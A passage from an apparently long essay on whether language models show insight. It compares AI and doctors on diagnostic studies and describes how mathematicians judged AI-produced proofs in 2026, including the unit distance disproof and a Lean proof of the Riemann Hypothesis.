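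This doesn't distinguish the model from every skilled person who works on a brief. A trainee may write most of a brief and leave a senior lawyer to sign it, and nobody concludes that the trainee's drafting is poor. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* covers a Delaware case in which a local lawyer received a brief at the last minute that cited invented authorities. He still took responsibility for its errors, but the judge fined only the other two lawyers.

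## Medical diagnosis

A doctor often has to ask for the fact that decides a diagnosis. Suppose a woman of 50 arrives at a hospital suddenly short of breath. The doctor lists the conditions that could explain this, which might include pneumonia, a panic attack and a blood clot in the lung. This list is called a differential diagnosis. The doctor then chooses questions and tests that would help tell these conditions apart, and revises the list as the results come in.

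### One update with numbers

Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 patients like this one have a clot, so that the prior probability is 20 per cent. A scan shows a clot in 90 per cent of the patients who have one, and wrongly shows one in 5 per cent of those who don't. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

| | Scan shows a clot | Scan shows none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a clot | 180 | 20 | 200 |
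| Patients without | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| All patients | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

probability of a clot after a positive scan = 180 ÷ 220 ≈ 0.82

probability of a clot after a negative scan = 20 ÷ 780 ≈ 0.03

These are the posterior probabilities. The same positive scan implies a much lower probability of a clot in a patient whose history makes one unlikely. If the prior is 2 per cent, 1,000 such patients produce 18 true positives and 49 false ones, so the posterior is 27 per cent. Someone who took the scan's 90 per cent to be this patient's chance of having a clot would overestimate that chance more than threefold.

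The choice of test also matters. If 60 per cent of patients with a clot have a fast pulse, but so do 50 per cent of patients without a clot, a fast pulse raises the first patient's probability of a clot only from 20 to 23 per cent.

Whatever route a doctor or a model takes, a good answer has to come out close to these sums.

### GPT-3 on 48 short cases

Researchers tested GPT-3 on 48 invented patients, each described in a few dozen plain words. OpenAI's engineers confirmed that the descriptions were not in its training data. Each prompt included one solved case as an example. GPT-3's answers can change with the example, so the researchers ran each case with each of the other 47 as the example. For comparison, American adults answered after searching the internet, and 21 primary care doctors answered without searching.

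| | GPT-3 | Lay adults | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right disease among the top three | 88% | 54% | 96% |
| The same, emergencies only | 75% | 43% | 94% |
| Right about whether the patient needed care that day | 71% | 74% | 91% |

GPT-3 was much closer to the doctors than to the public at naming diseases. At triage, deciding how urgently a patient needs care, it did no better than the public, and guessing would have been right about half the time. The researchers suspected that it had learned some of its advice from non-medical sources such as message boards. Another likely reason is that urgency depends on how harmful a mistake would be as well as on how likely the disease is. A doctor may send someone to hospital over a disease that is probably absent, because missing it could be fatal, but the text-prediction loss used to train GPT-3 does not measure that harm.

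The researchers also used the 47 runs to measure GPT-3's confidence. The diagnoses it repeated most consistently were generally the most likely to be right. This is evidence that probabilities of text are related to probabilities of disease, though the link was far from dependable. Outside the main test, GPT-3 once answered that smoking during pregnancy was safe.

Models soon did about as well as doctors on short written cases. In *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4*, GPT-4 gave the right main diagnosis in 44 of 45 cases and the doctors did in 41, a difference that chance could explain.

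### Real patients in an emergency department

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on the records of 76 real patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. o1 and two experienced doctors each listed possible diagnoses from the records as they stood at three points: after a nurse's first assessment, after an emergency doctor's examination, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Two other doctors then scored the lists without knowing who or what had produced them.

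| Lists with the right diagnosis or one very close | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the nurse's assessment | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| After the emergency doctor's examination | 72% | 62% | 53% |
| On admission | 82% | 79% | 70% |

An earlier version of the study, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, explains how the researchers hid the source of each answer. They reduced each answer to at most five disease names and spelled out the abbreviations, so the judges never saw the original wording. The judges usually could not identify the source, with one answering "can't tell" 84 per cent of the time and the other 94 per cent.

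The model's lead was largest at the start, when the least information was available. By admission, its lead over the better of the two doctors had shrunk to two patients.

However, the nurse's entry in the records already included a presumptive diagnosis, and the later notes included the treating doctors' assessments. Both o1 and the two doctors it was compared with could read these, so the comparison was fair, but it tested a second opinion more than a diagnosis from scratch. The two doctors also specialized in internal medicine rather than emergency medicine. The researchers sampled only patients whom the hospital admitted, so the study did not measure how often o1 would suspect a serious disease in someone who could safely go home.

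Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, praised Brodeur and colleagues' paper but objected to a press release about it, pointing out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that o1 had not made decisions in real time or managed any patients. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, because emergency doctors often care less about the exact diagnosis than about what to do now and who needs a hospital bed.

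The same study tested an earlier version, o1-preview, on several sets of written cases. On five cases about what to do next for a patient, its median score was 89 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for doctors who had their usual reference sources. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd replies that it's unclear how much of this gap comes from the model's ability. If a marking scheme gives points for every sensible measure mentioned, it favours long answers, and busy doctors tend to write short ones.

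Six other cases have never been published, so they are less likely to have been in o1-preview's training data. The model's median score on these cases was 97 per cent and the doctors' was 74 per cent, but with so few cases the difference was just short of statistical significance. The model was also not significantly better than doctors at listing the diseases that would be most dangerous to miss.

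### Deciding what to ask

In all of these tests, someone else had decided what to find out about the patient. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) left that decision to the solver. The study turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises that begin with two or three sentences about a patient. The solver has to request everything else from a language model that holds the full file. If the solver orders a test that the real patient never had, the model makes up a result that fits the case. Every test has a price, and each round of questions counts as a $300 visit.

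Nori and colleagues at Microsoft also built a system in which one model plays a panel of five doctors. "Dr. Hypothesis" keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding, much as in the clot example. Others choose the tests that best distinguish those diseases, argue against the leading diagnosis, and object to unnecessary expense.

| Solver | Correct | Average cost per case |
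|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 79% | $7,850 |
| o3 as a panel, on a budget | 80% | $2,396 |
| o3 as several panels | 86% | $7,184 |

The doctors attempted only the 56 newest cases. Most of these were published after the models' training data ended, and the models generally did better on them than on the full set, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the scores. The grader was o3, which might have favoured its own answers. But when doctors regraded a sample, they mostly agreed with o3, and in four of the five disagreements they thought it had been too strict.

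One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. Used on its own, o3 settled on a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered tests including a brain scan, and gave a wrong diagnosis at a total cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons within the hospital from the first round and asked the patient about hand sanitiser. He admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed the diagnosis. The total cost was $795. Thinking to ask that question was an insight in the ordinary sense of the word. Both solvers used the same model, so the different results came from how the researchers had organised its work. Doctors had helped design the panel, so they deserve some of the credit for the way it looked for contrary evidence.

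The figure of 20 per cent understates doctors' normal accuracy, because the journal chooses difficult cases and all the doctors were generalists, who would ordinarily refer such patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues also barred them from using search engines, textbooks or other doctors' help, because the answers were online. The models could not search either, but they had trained on far more medical text than any generalist can remember. The result is therefore strong evidence that the models have broad knowledge and can apply it, but weaker evidence that they would outperform a hospital, where generalists can consult specialists. The cases also included no healthy patients, so the researchers could not measure false alarms.

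Simon wanted psychologists to compare people and programs step by step. Diagnostic exercises like these could support such a comparison because the questions come in order, but Nori and colleagues mainly compared final answers and costs.

### Tests meant to separate reasoning from recognition

Script concordance tests assess how a new fact changes a judgement, rather than the final diagnosis. Their name refers to "illness scripts", the outlines of diseases that doctors build up from the patients they see. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008) recommend them in *Script Concordance Tests* for ambiguous or uncertain situations.

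A question might describe a doctor who is considering a clot in a breathless woman's lung and then learns that she got off a long flight yesterday. The candidate chooses whether this makes a clot much less likely, less likely, as likely as before, more likely or much more likely. Usually, a panel of experts answers first to set the scoring. If six of ten experts choose "more likely" and three choose "much more likely", the first answer earns full marks and the second earns half.

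PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises a 2025 study in which McCoy and colleagues gave models 750 such questions from ten collections. According to AusDoc's *AI can’t beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test*, the models often did worse than senior residents, who are doctors in the later years of specialist training. McCoy blamed overconfidence. The news site ICT&health reports his conclusion that advanced models give too much weight to trivial details and fail to revise their conclusions when the facts about a patient change. He found that some training meant to make models more helpful had made this worse. An earlier report of the work, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, adds that o1-preview scored below GPT-4o, although it usually did better on other medical tests.

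However, the scores measure agreement with experts, who can be wrong about probabilities. If a panel gave too much weight to a positive scan in the patient with a 2 per cent prior, a candidate who calculated the probability correctly would lose marks.

Brodeur and colleagues instead compared revised estimates with reference figures. They used five cases in which 553 practitioners, most of them doctors, had estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test. The practitioners' estimates varied far more than those of GPT-4 or o1-preview, partly because the researchers asked each model the same question 100 times but asked each practitioner once. In a case of suspected heart disease, o1-preview's estimates after the test were much closer to the reference figures than the practitioners' were. This suggests that a model can revise a probability well when asked for one, even if it overreacts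 when asked only whether a new fact matters.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took multiple-choice questions from a standard medical exam collection and replaced the right option with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now correct. In one, the right answer had been "Reassurance", so a model now had to reject every other option. Bedi and colleagues argued that a model that truly reasoned should do as well as before, because the medicine had not changed.

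| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% | 9 |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% | 16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 43% | 38 |

The scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o fell by 26, 34 and 37 points, though not necessarily in that order, because the paper's text and table match the drops to the models differently. The scores of the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, fell least.

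Llama's 38-point drop is hard to explain unless the model often relied on recognizing a familiar answer. The smaller drops are weaker evidence of this, because the altered questions are harder even for someone who reasons. Choosing "none" requires enough confidence to reject every other option, rather than just picking the best one. Medical students would probably lose marks too, but Bedi and colleagues did not test any people.

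Newer models have shown a related weakness on other tests. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, a 2026 study of prenatal diagnosis, reports that ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got every matching question right. But on questions that described a patient, even the best model scored up to 25 percentage points below the chief physician.

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports how 21 models handled 29 cases that unfold in stages. According to Medical Economics, the models named the right disease more than 90 per cent of the time when given complete information, but failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80 per cent of the time. Newer models generally did better. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, reports combined scores from 64 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 78 per cent for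 Grok 4 and GPT-5. The researchers switched off web search and optional reasoning settings where they could, so the same systems may do better in normal use.

This seems to conflict with the Boston study, where o1's lead was largest at the start of a case. But Brodeur and colleagues scored a list highly if it contained the right disease or something very close. Such a list can still omit other diseases that a careful doctor would want to rule out.

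### When the public asks the questions

Patients seldom describe themselves the way a written case would describe them. In an earlier study reported by Harvard Medical School, four models did well on exam-style questions but worse when they had to get the same kind of information through conversation.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested language models with real people as users. They randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each participant read about an everyday medical problem, such as a sudden severe headache, as if it were their own. They then named the conditions it might be and chose one of five responses, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

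Given the full description of a case, the models alone named a relevant condition 95 per cent of the time. In conversation with participants, they mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 per cent of cases. Participants included a relevant condition in their final answers less than 35 per cent of the time, less often than the group without a model did.

People often left out important symptoms, including in the opening messages of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions, only about a third of them correct, and people were poor at choosing among them. Small differences in wording could also greatly change the model's advice. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar terms, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

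The models did less well at choosing a response. On their own they chose correctly only 56 per cent of the time, and people using them chose correctly in fewer than 45 per cent of cases, about the same as people without a model. GPT-3 had also been better at naming a disease than at judging its urgency.

Doctors see the same kinds of people, and part of their skill is knowing which symptoms a patient may not think worth mentioning, so the participants are not solely to blame. On this evidence, the models lacked that skill. However, all three models date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues did not have doctors interview the participants for comparison.

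The experiment also casts doubt on tests that use a language model in place of people. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61 per cent of the time, but which problems were hard for them was unrelated to which were hard for real people. In Nori and colleagues' study, a language model also answered the solvers' questions, promptly and in clinical language.

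### What a written case leaves out

Before a case is written up, someone has examined the patient and decided what to record. A doctor notices that a patient winces when she presses one side of his abdomen, or that he is more distressed than he says. Brodeur and colleagues studied only text and point out that much medical information is not text. They add that doctors have often tidied up the cases in such tests, which may make the models look more capable than they are.

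*Evaluation of large language models in a pulmonology outpatient clinic* (2026) followed 120 patients of a lung clinic and gave the models chest X-rays and clinical data. ChatGPT-5.2 matched the reference diagnosis for 65 per cent of patients, Microsoft Copilot for 63 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash for 48 per cent, compared with 91 per cent for the doctors' primary diagnosis. Some of that gap may come from doctors' tendency to agree with one another. Because the study was observational, it can't show whether a model's advice would have left patients better or worse off.

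Real records also have gaps and mistakes. A patient may forget to mention a drug, or a laboratory may mix up two samples, and the doctor has to suspect the error before she can correct for it. The models in Bedi and colleagues' test had trouble rejecting all the answers offered, which is a simpler version of the same problem.

Written cases usually stop once the solver has named the disease. For a patient with a mild cough, a doctor may reasonably make no diagnosis and ask him to come back if he is no better in two weeks. Waiting is a test, since most infections will have cleared by then and a tumour will not. If he returns, the doctor learns something about her first judgement, the kind of feedback Kahneman and Klein thought reliable intuition needs. A model doesn't get this feedback from an ordinary consultation, though a hospital could record what happened to its patients and developers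 could train on the results.

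## New results in mathematics and science

Mathematicians can check a proof as soon as they have it, and a computer can check one written in a formal language. Developers have used these checks to train models and to separate their good answers from bad ones. In 2026, their systems began to answer questions that had been open for decades. A model can't have memorised a solution that nobody had found, and experts can say whether they would have called the answer an insight if it had come from a colleague.

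### What developers have added since GPT-3

Developers trained these systems, like other reasoning models, by reinforcement on checkable answers as well as by text prediction. They also let the systems use far more computing per problem than GPT-3 used in its single pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that OpenAI credited both changes for its model's gold-medal score in the company's own trial of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Some systems consist of many copies running at once. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on one problem about fluids, according to TVP World.

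Many of the results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to turn up in another. As SiliconANGLE (2026) points out, people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the answer matters.

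These results can't show that text prediction alone is enough, because the systems add so much to it. To test that, a developer would have to give the same problems and computing time to a model before its reinforcement training. None of the announcements discussed here reports such a test.

### The unit distance problem

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture of Paul Erdős, a mathematician who posed many hundreds of problems. Nine mathematicians checked the proof, shortened it and gave their opinions of it in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

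In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives nearly two for each point. Erdős did better by taking a longer distance on the grid as his unit. A step of 1 across and 8 up has length √65 (1 + 64 = 65), and so does a step of 4 across and 7 up (16 + 49 = 65). Counting every direction, 16 steps have this length, so a point well inside the grid has 16 neighbours at that distance. Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes 1 puts all 16 exactly one unit away.

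| Squared distance | Prime factors | Neighbours of an inner point |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 65 | 5 × 13 | 16 |
| 1,105 | 5 × 13 × 17 | 32 |

Each new prime of the right kind doubles the number of neighbours. But the primes get larger, so the distance grows, and the grid has to be much bigger before most points have all their neighbours. The number of pairs therefore grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better:

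for every ε > 0, there are fewer than n^(1 + ε) unit pairs once n is large enough

The model found that this fails for some fixed ε. Each grid point corresponds to a number of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Among these numbers, 5 is no longer prime, because it splits into (2 + i) × (2 − i). The doubling comes from the choice between two factors that each prime offers when it splits this way. Erdős used more and more primes in this one number system. The model's key idea was to keep a fixed set of primes and move through a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems, in which those primes split into more and more factors. The choices multiply as before, but the primes don't get any larger.

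More complicated number systems usually spread their numbers out more thinly, which could cancel the gain. In the 1960s, Golod and Shafarevich showed how to build infinite towers of number systems in which this spreading stays under control, and the model used towers of that kind. The numbers in these systems form a pattern in many dimensions, but two numbers that are 1 apart in one coordinate are 1 apart in all of them. Each coordinate is a point in the plane, so the model could keep just one coordinate of each number without losing the unit distances.

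The guaranteed gain is tiny. Alon and colleagues work out an example in which ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so Erdős's grid is still better for any number of points that anyone could draw. But his conjecture is false, because it covered all large n.

### A new idea or a skilled use of known ones

Most of the ideas had already been published. Mathematicians had used such towers to design codes and pack spheres, and one of the main steps resembles a well-known argument by Ellenberg and Venkatesh. The new idea was to let the number system grow without limit in this problem, which is at least combinatorial creativity in Boden's terms.

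Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains why people may have missed it. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick another number system, keep it fixed and take larger and larger regions of it. Every such system gives Erdős's result again, so a mathematician who tried several would see no improvement and have no reason to try a whole sequence of them. The successful approach keeps the region fixed and lets the system grow. That change closely resembles restructuring, because the solver has to swap what varies and what stays the same, and work on the old version gives no sign of getting closer to a solution.

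Arul Shankar read the model's written reasoning, most of which was spent looking for a counterexample, although nearly everyone believed Erdős was right. The model went through a wide range of ideas quickly, then worked methodically once it reached the right one. It kept hold of its best idea, unlike the models that attempted Japanese riddles, which had often written down the right answer and then dropped it. Shankar concluded that current models can have original, ingenious ideas.

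Timothy Gowers was more cautious. He suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For this proof, the hints would include "look for a counterexample" and a suggestion to try number systems of increasing complexity while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers suspects that the full set is fairly short, and much shorter than the set for Guth and Katz's solution to a related Erdős problem, which used several surprising tools. He would still have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation.

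Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the right expertise could have found a counterexample in about the time its members spent studying the model's counterexample. But nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample and failed. He had thought of letting the systems grow, but such constructions are hard to follow and often fail. He warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished. His experience counts against treating this one as routine, and a person who had found it would have been credited with an insight in the ordinary sense of the word.

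Experts were more critical of some later results. In August OpenAI published ten results from GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper credit. One answered an old question about whether simpler groups can always approximate a more complicated one. (In mathematics, a group is a set whose members combine according to fixed rules.) Its key step joined ideas from a 2016 paper and a 2019 paper. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

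A model's contribution can look larger than it was when earlier work isn't credited. In October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI vice-president Kevin Weil claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The model had found solutions that other people had already published, which is useful but isn't discovery.

### Success by trying often enough

A sceptic can argue that many of these results don't require insight. If a system makes enough attempts and a checker throws out the failures, it may eventually produce something correct. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works roughly this way. A language model proposes changes to programs, and the system keeps the ones that score better. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. The system slightly improved the best known solution to 23 of them and matched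 the best known solution to 36.

Companies rarely say how often their models fail. OpenAI admitted that Astra had failed on other major problems but did not say how many, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*. Epoch AI, a research organisation, therefore ran a test that counts every failure. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a public list of Erdős's problems, chose 68 that were open in August 2026 and that he considered difficult and important. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the results for five models, which each had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a Lean proof. Astra solved two problems and the other four solved none.

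Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varying setups. Astra solved five of the problems at least once, and the computing cost more than $220,000 in total.

| Problem | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

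Astra succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts at these five problems and in none of 172 attempts at the rest. If repeated attempts alone explained the successes, they would be spread over more problems, with fewer on each. Repetition may explain the successes on problems 548 and 571, but not those on 74 and 126. Each attempt could include many hours of trial and error, so the figures don't rule out search within an attempt as the explanation.

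Requiring a Lean proof also makes the test harder than ordinary mathematics. The model's unit distance proof was 18 pages long, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem that the paper could cite. The mathematicians checked the 18 pages by reading them, so Lean can't explain how the model found that proof.

Gowers's measure gives a rough idea of how much blind search can achieve. A solver who lacks a hint can try every possible hint of that length, and each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. There are about 1,000 possible 10-bit hints and about 10¹⁵ possible 50-bit hints. If 10,000 agents each tried 1,000 different ideas, together they could make up for a missing hint of about 23 bits. Blind search can therefore replace a short hint but not a long one, so a system that finds a proof needing long hints must be choosing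 its guesses well. If Gowers is right that the unit distance proof needs few hints, finding it is a weaker test of whether a system guesses well than finding Guth and Katz's proof would have been.

Defenders reply that people also try and discard ideas. Mathematicians fill notebooks with failed attempts, and Kaplan and Simon thought that insight itself was a search among ways of representing a problem. But unlike a system that merely starts again, people also learn from their failures. Some systems now keep a record of earlier attempts. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access, arrived at the central structure of the unit distance proof. The run took 15 rounds, and the system passed partial results, objections and failed attempts from each round to the next. The researchers chose the problem knowing that a counterexample existed, so this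 was an easier test than the original.

The reply refutes the claim that search excludes insight, but a difference of degree remains. De Groot found that chess masters considered better moves than weaker players but did not consider more moves. A model that tries a vast range of ideas before finding a good one is less like a master in this respect. Bloom attributes the models' surprising successes to superhuman patience, knowledge of a huge range of techniques, and the pursuit of paths that a person might dismiss as a waste of time.

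### What checking has found

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each family answers one problem, the model produced a publishable result for about one problem in eleven.

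The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean versions. Some of the rest may be hard to assess. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says that a journal submission as unintelligible as one of the papers "would have gone straight into the bin". But the release also contains solutions to many of Bloom's 68 problems. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 as solved, a count that includes problems people or models had solved elsewhere.

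OpenAI's best-known claim concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Scientific American explains that this answers the prize problem as written, but many experts have in mind a fluid with no such force, and it isn't clear that the method extends to that case.

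Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge then found that the Lean proof and the accompanying paper do not match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a genuine solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on the problem themselves, allege that OpenAI had access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this.

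### Proofs that nobody yet understands

On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary written proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks and found no errors. His attempt at a readable account, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still depended on thirteen statements that it did not prove outright.

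Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude supplied key steps that he says he has not yet mastered. In Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* (2026), Brian Conrad calls it outrageous to release a proof without fully understanding it. Frank Calegari defends Alpöge, but compares him to someone who found the right book in a library of every possible book, and says work on the hypothesis can now begin.

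The Riemann proof makes it hard to assume that a correct result required insight. Experts could recognise an idea in the unit distance proof because the shortened version takes only a few pages. The Riemann proof may contain ideas as good or better, or it may succeed through an enormous amount of competent calculation. Alpöge himself expects most of the argument to become unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route. Until mathematicians have worked through it, they can credit Claude with helping to reach the answer but can't say what insight, if any, the answer required.

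Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, but mathematicians had not shown that it is consistent without approximations. On 10 November a committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI accepted a model's proof that it is. The committee checked that the Lean statement matched the problem but did not claim to understand the full 1,147 pages. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official problem, believes that ten people like Balaban could have finished the proof by the 1990s (Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*). On that account, the proof required labour and skill more than a new idea. Witten thinks that the other half of the problem, which has no comparable techniques to build on, is probably far from solved.

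Most sciences have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. In medicine or materials science, a system may propose thousands of explanations, but researchers have to test the promising ones on patients or samples, which costs far more than running Lean. A model working in these fields therefore needs to make fewer bad guesses.
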